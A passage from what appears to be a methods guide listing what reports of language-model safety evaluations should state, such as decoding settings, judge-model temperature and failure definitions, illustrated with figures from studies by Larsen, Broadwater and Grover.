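- **The full decoding setting.** This includes temperature, every truncation rule and the order in which the software applies them. "Default" is not enough, because defaults change. Larsen states explicitly that top-p and top-k were off.
- **The system around the model.** Larsen's list includes the software version, GPU, batch size, system prompt and a limit of 512 tokens per answer.
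- **The prompts and the number of outputs for each, separately for every setting.** Pooling settings mixes two kinds of variation. For Llama-3.1-8B, labels differed on 27.3% of requests across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, but on 5.1% to 23.6% at a single temperature.
- **The definition of a failure.** At $T = 0$, Broadwater found that Gemma failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS if only harmful answers counted. The ratio was 11.4 if answers without a clear refusal also counted, and 2.5 if incoherent answers did too.
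- **The judge and its own decoding setting.** Claude 3.5 Haiku, which labelled all four models' answers for Larsen, ran at its default temperature of 1. For 154 requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the same answer five times at $T = 0$, and the judge still labelled the copies differently for 9 of them.
- **An interval, and whether it applies to these prompts or to new ones.** Grover's results for OLMoE show that the same difference can be clear in one case and doubtful in the other.
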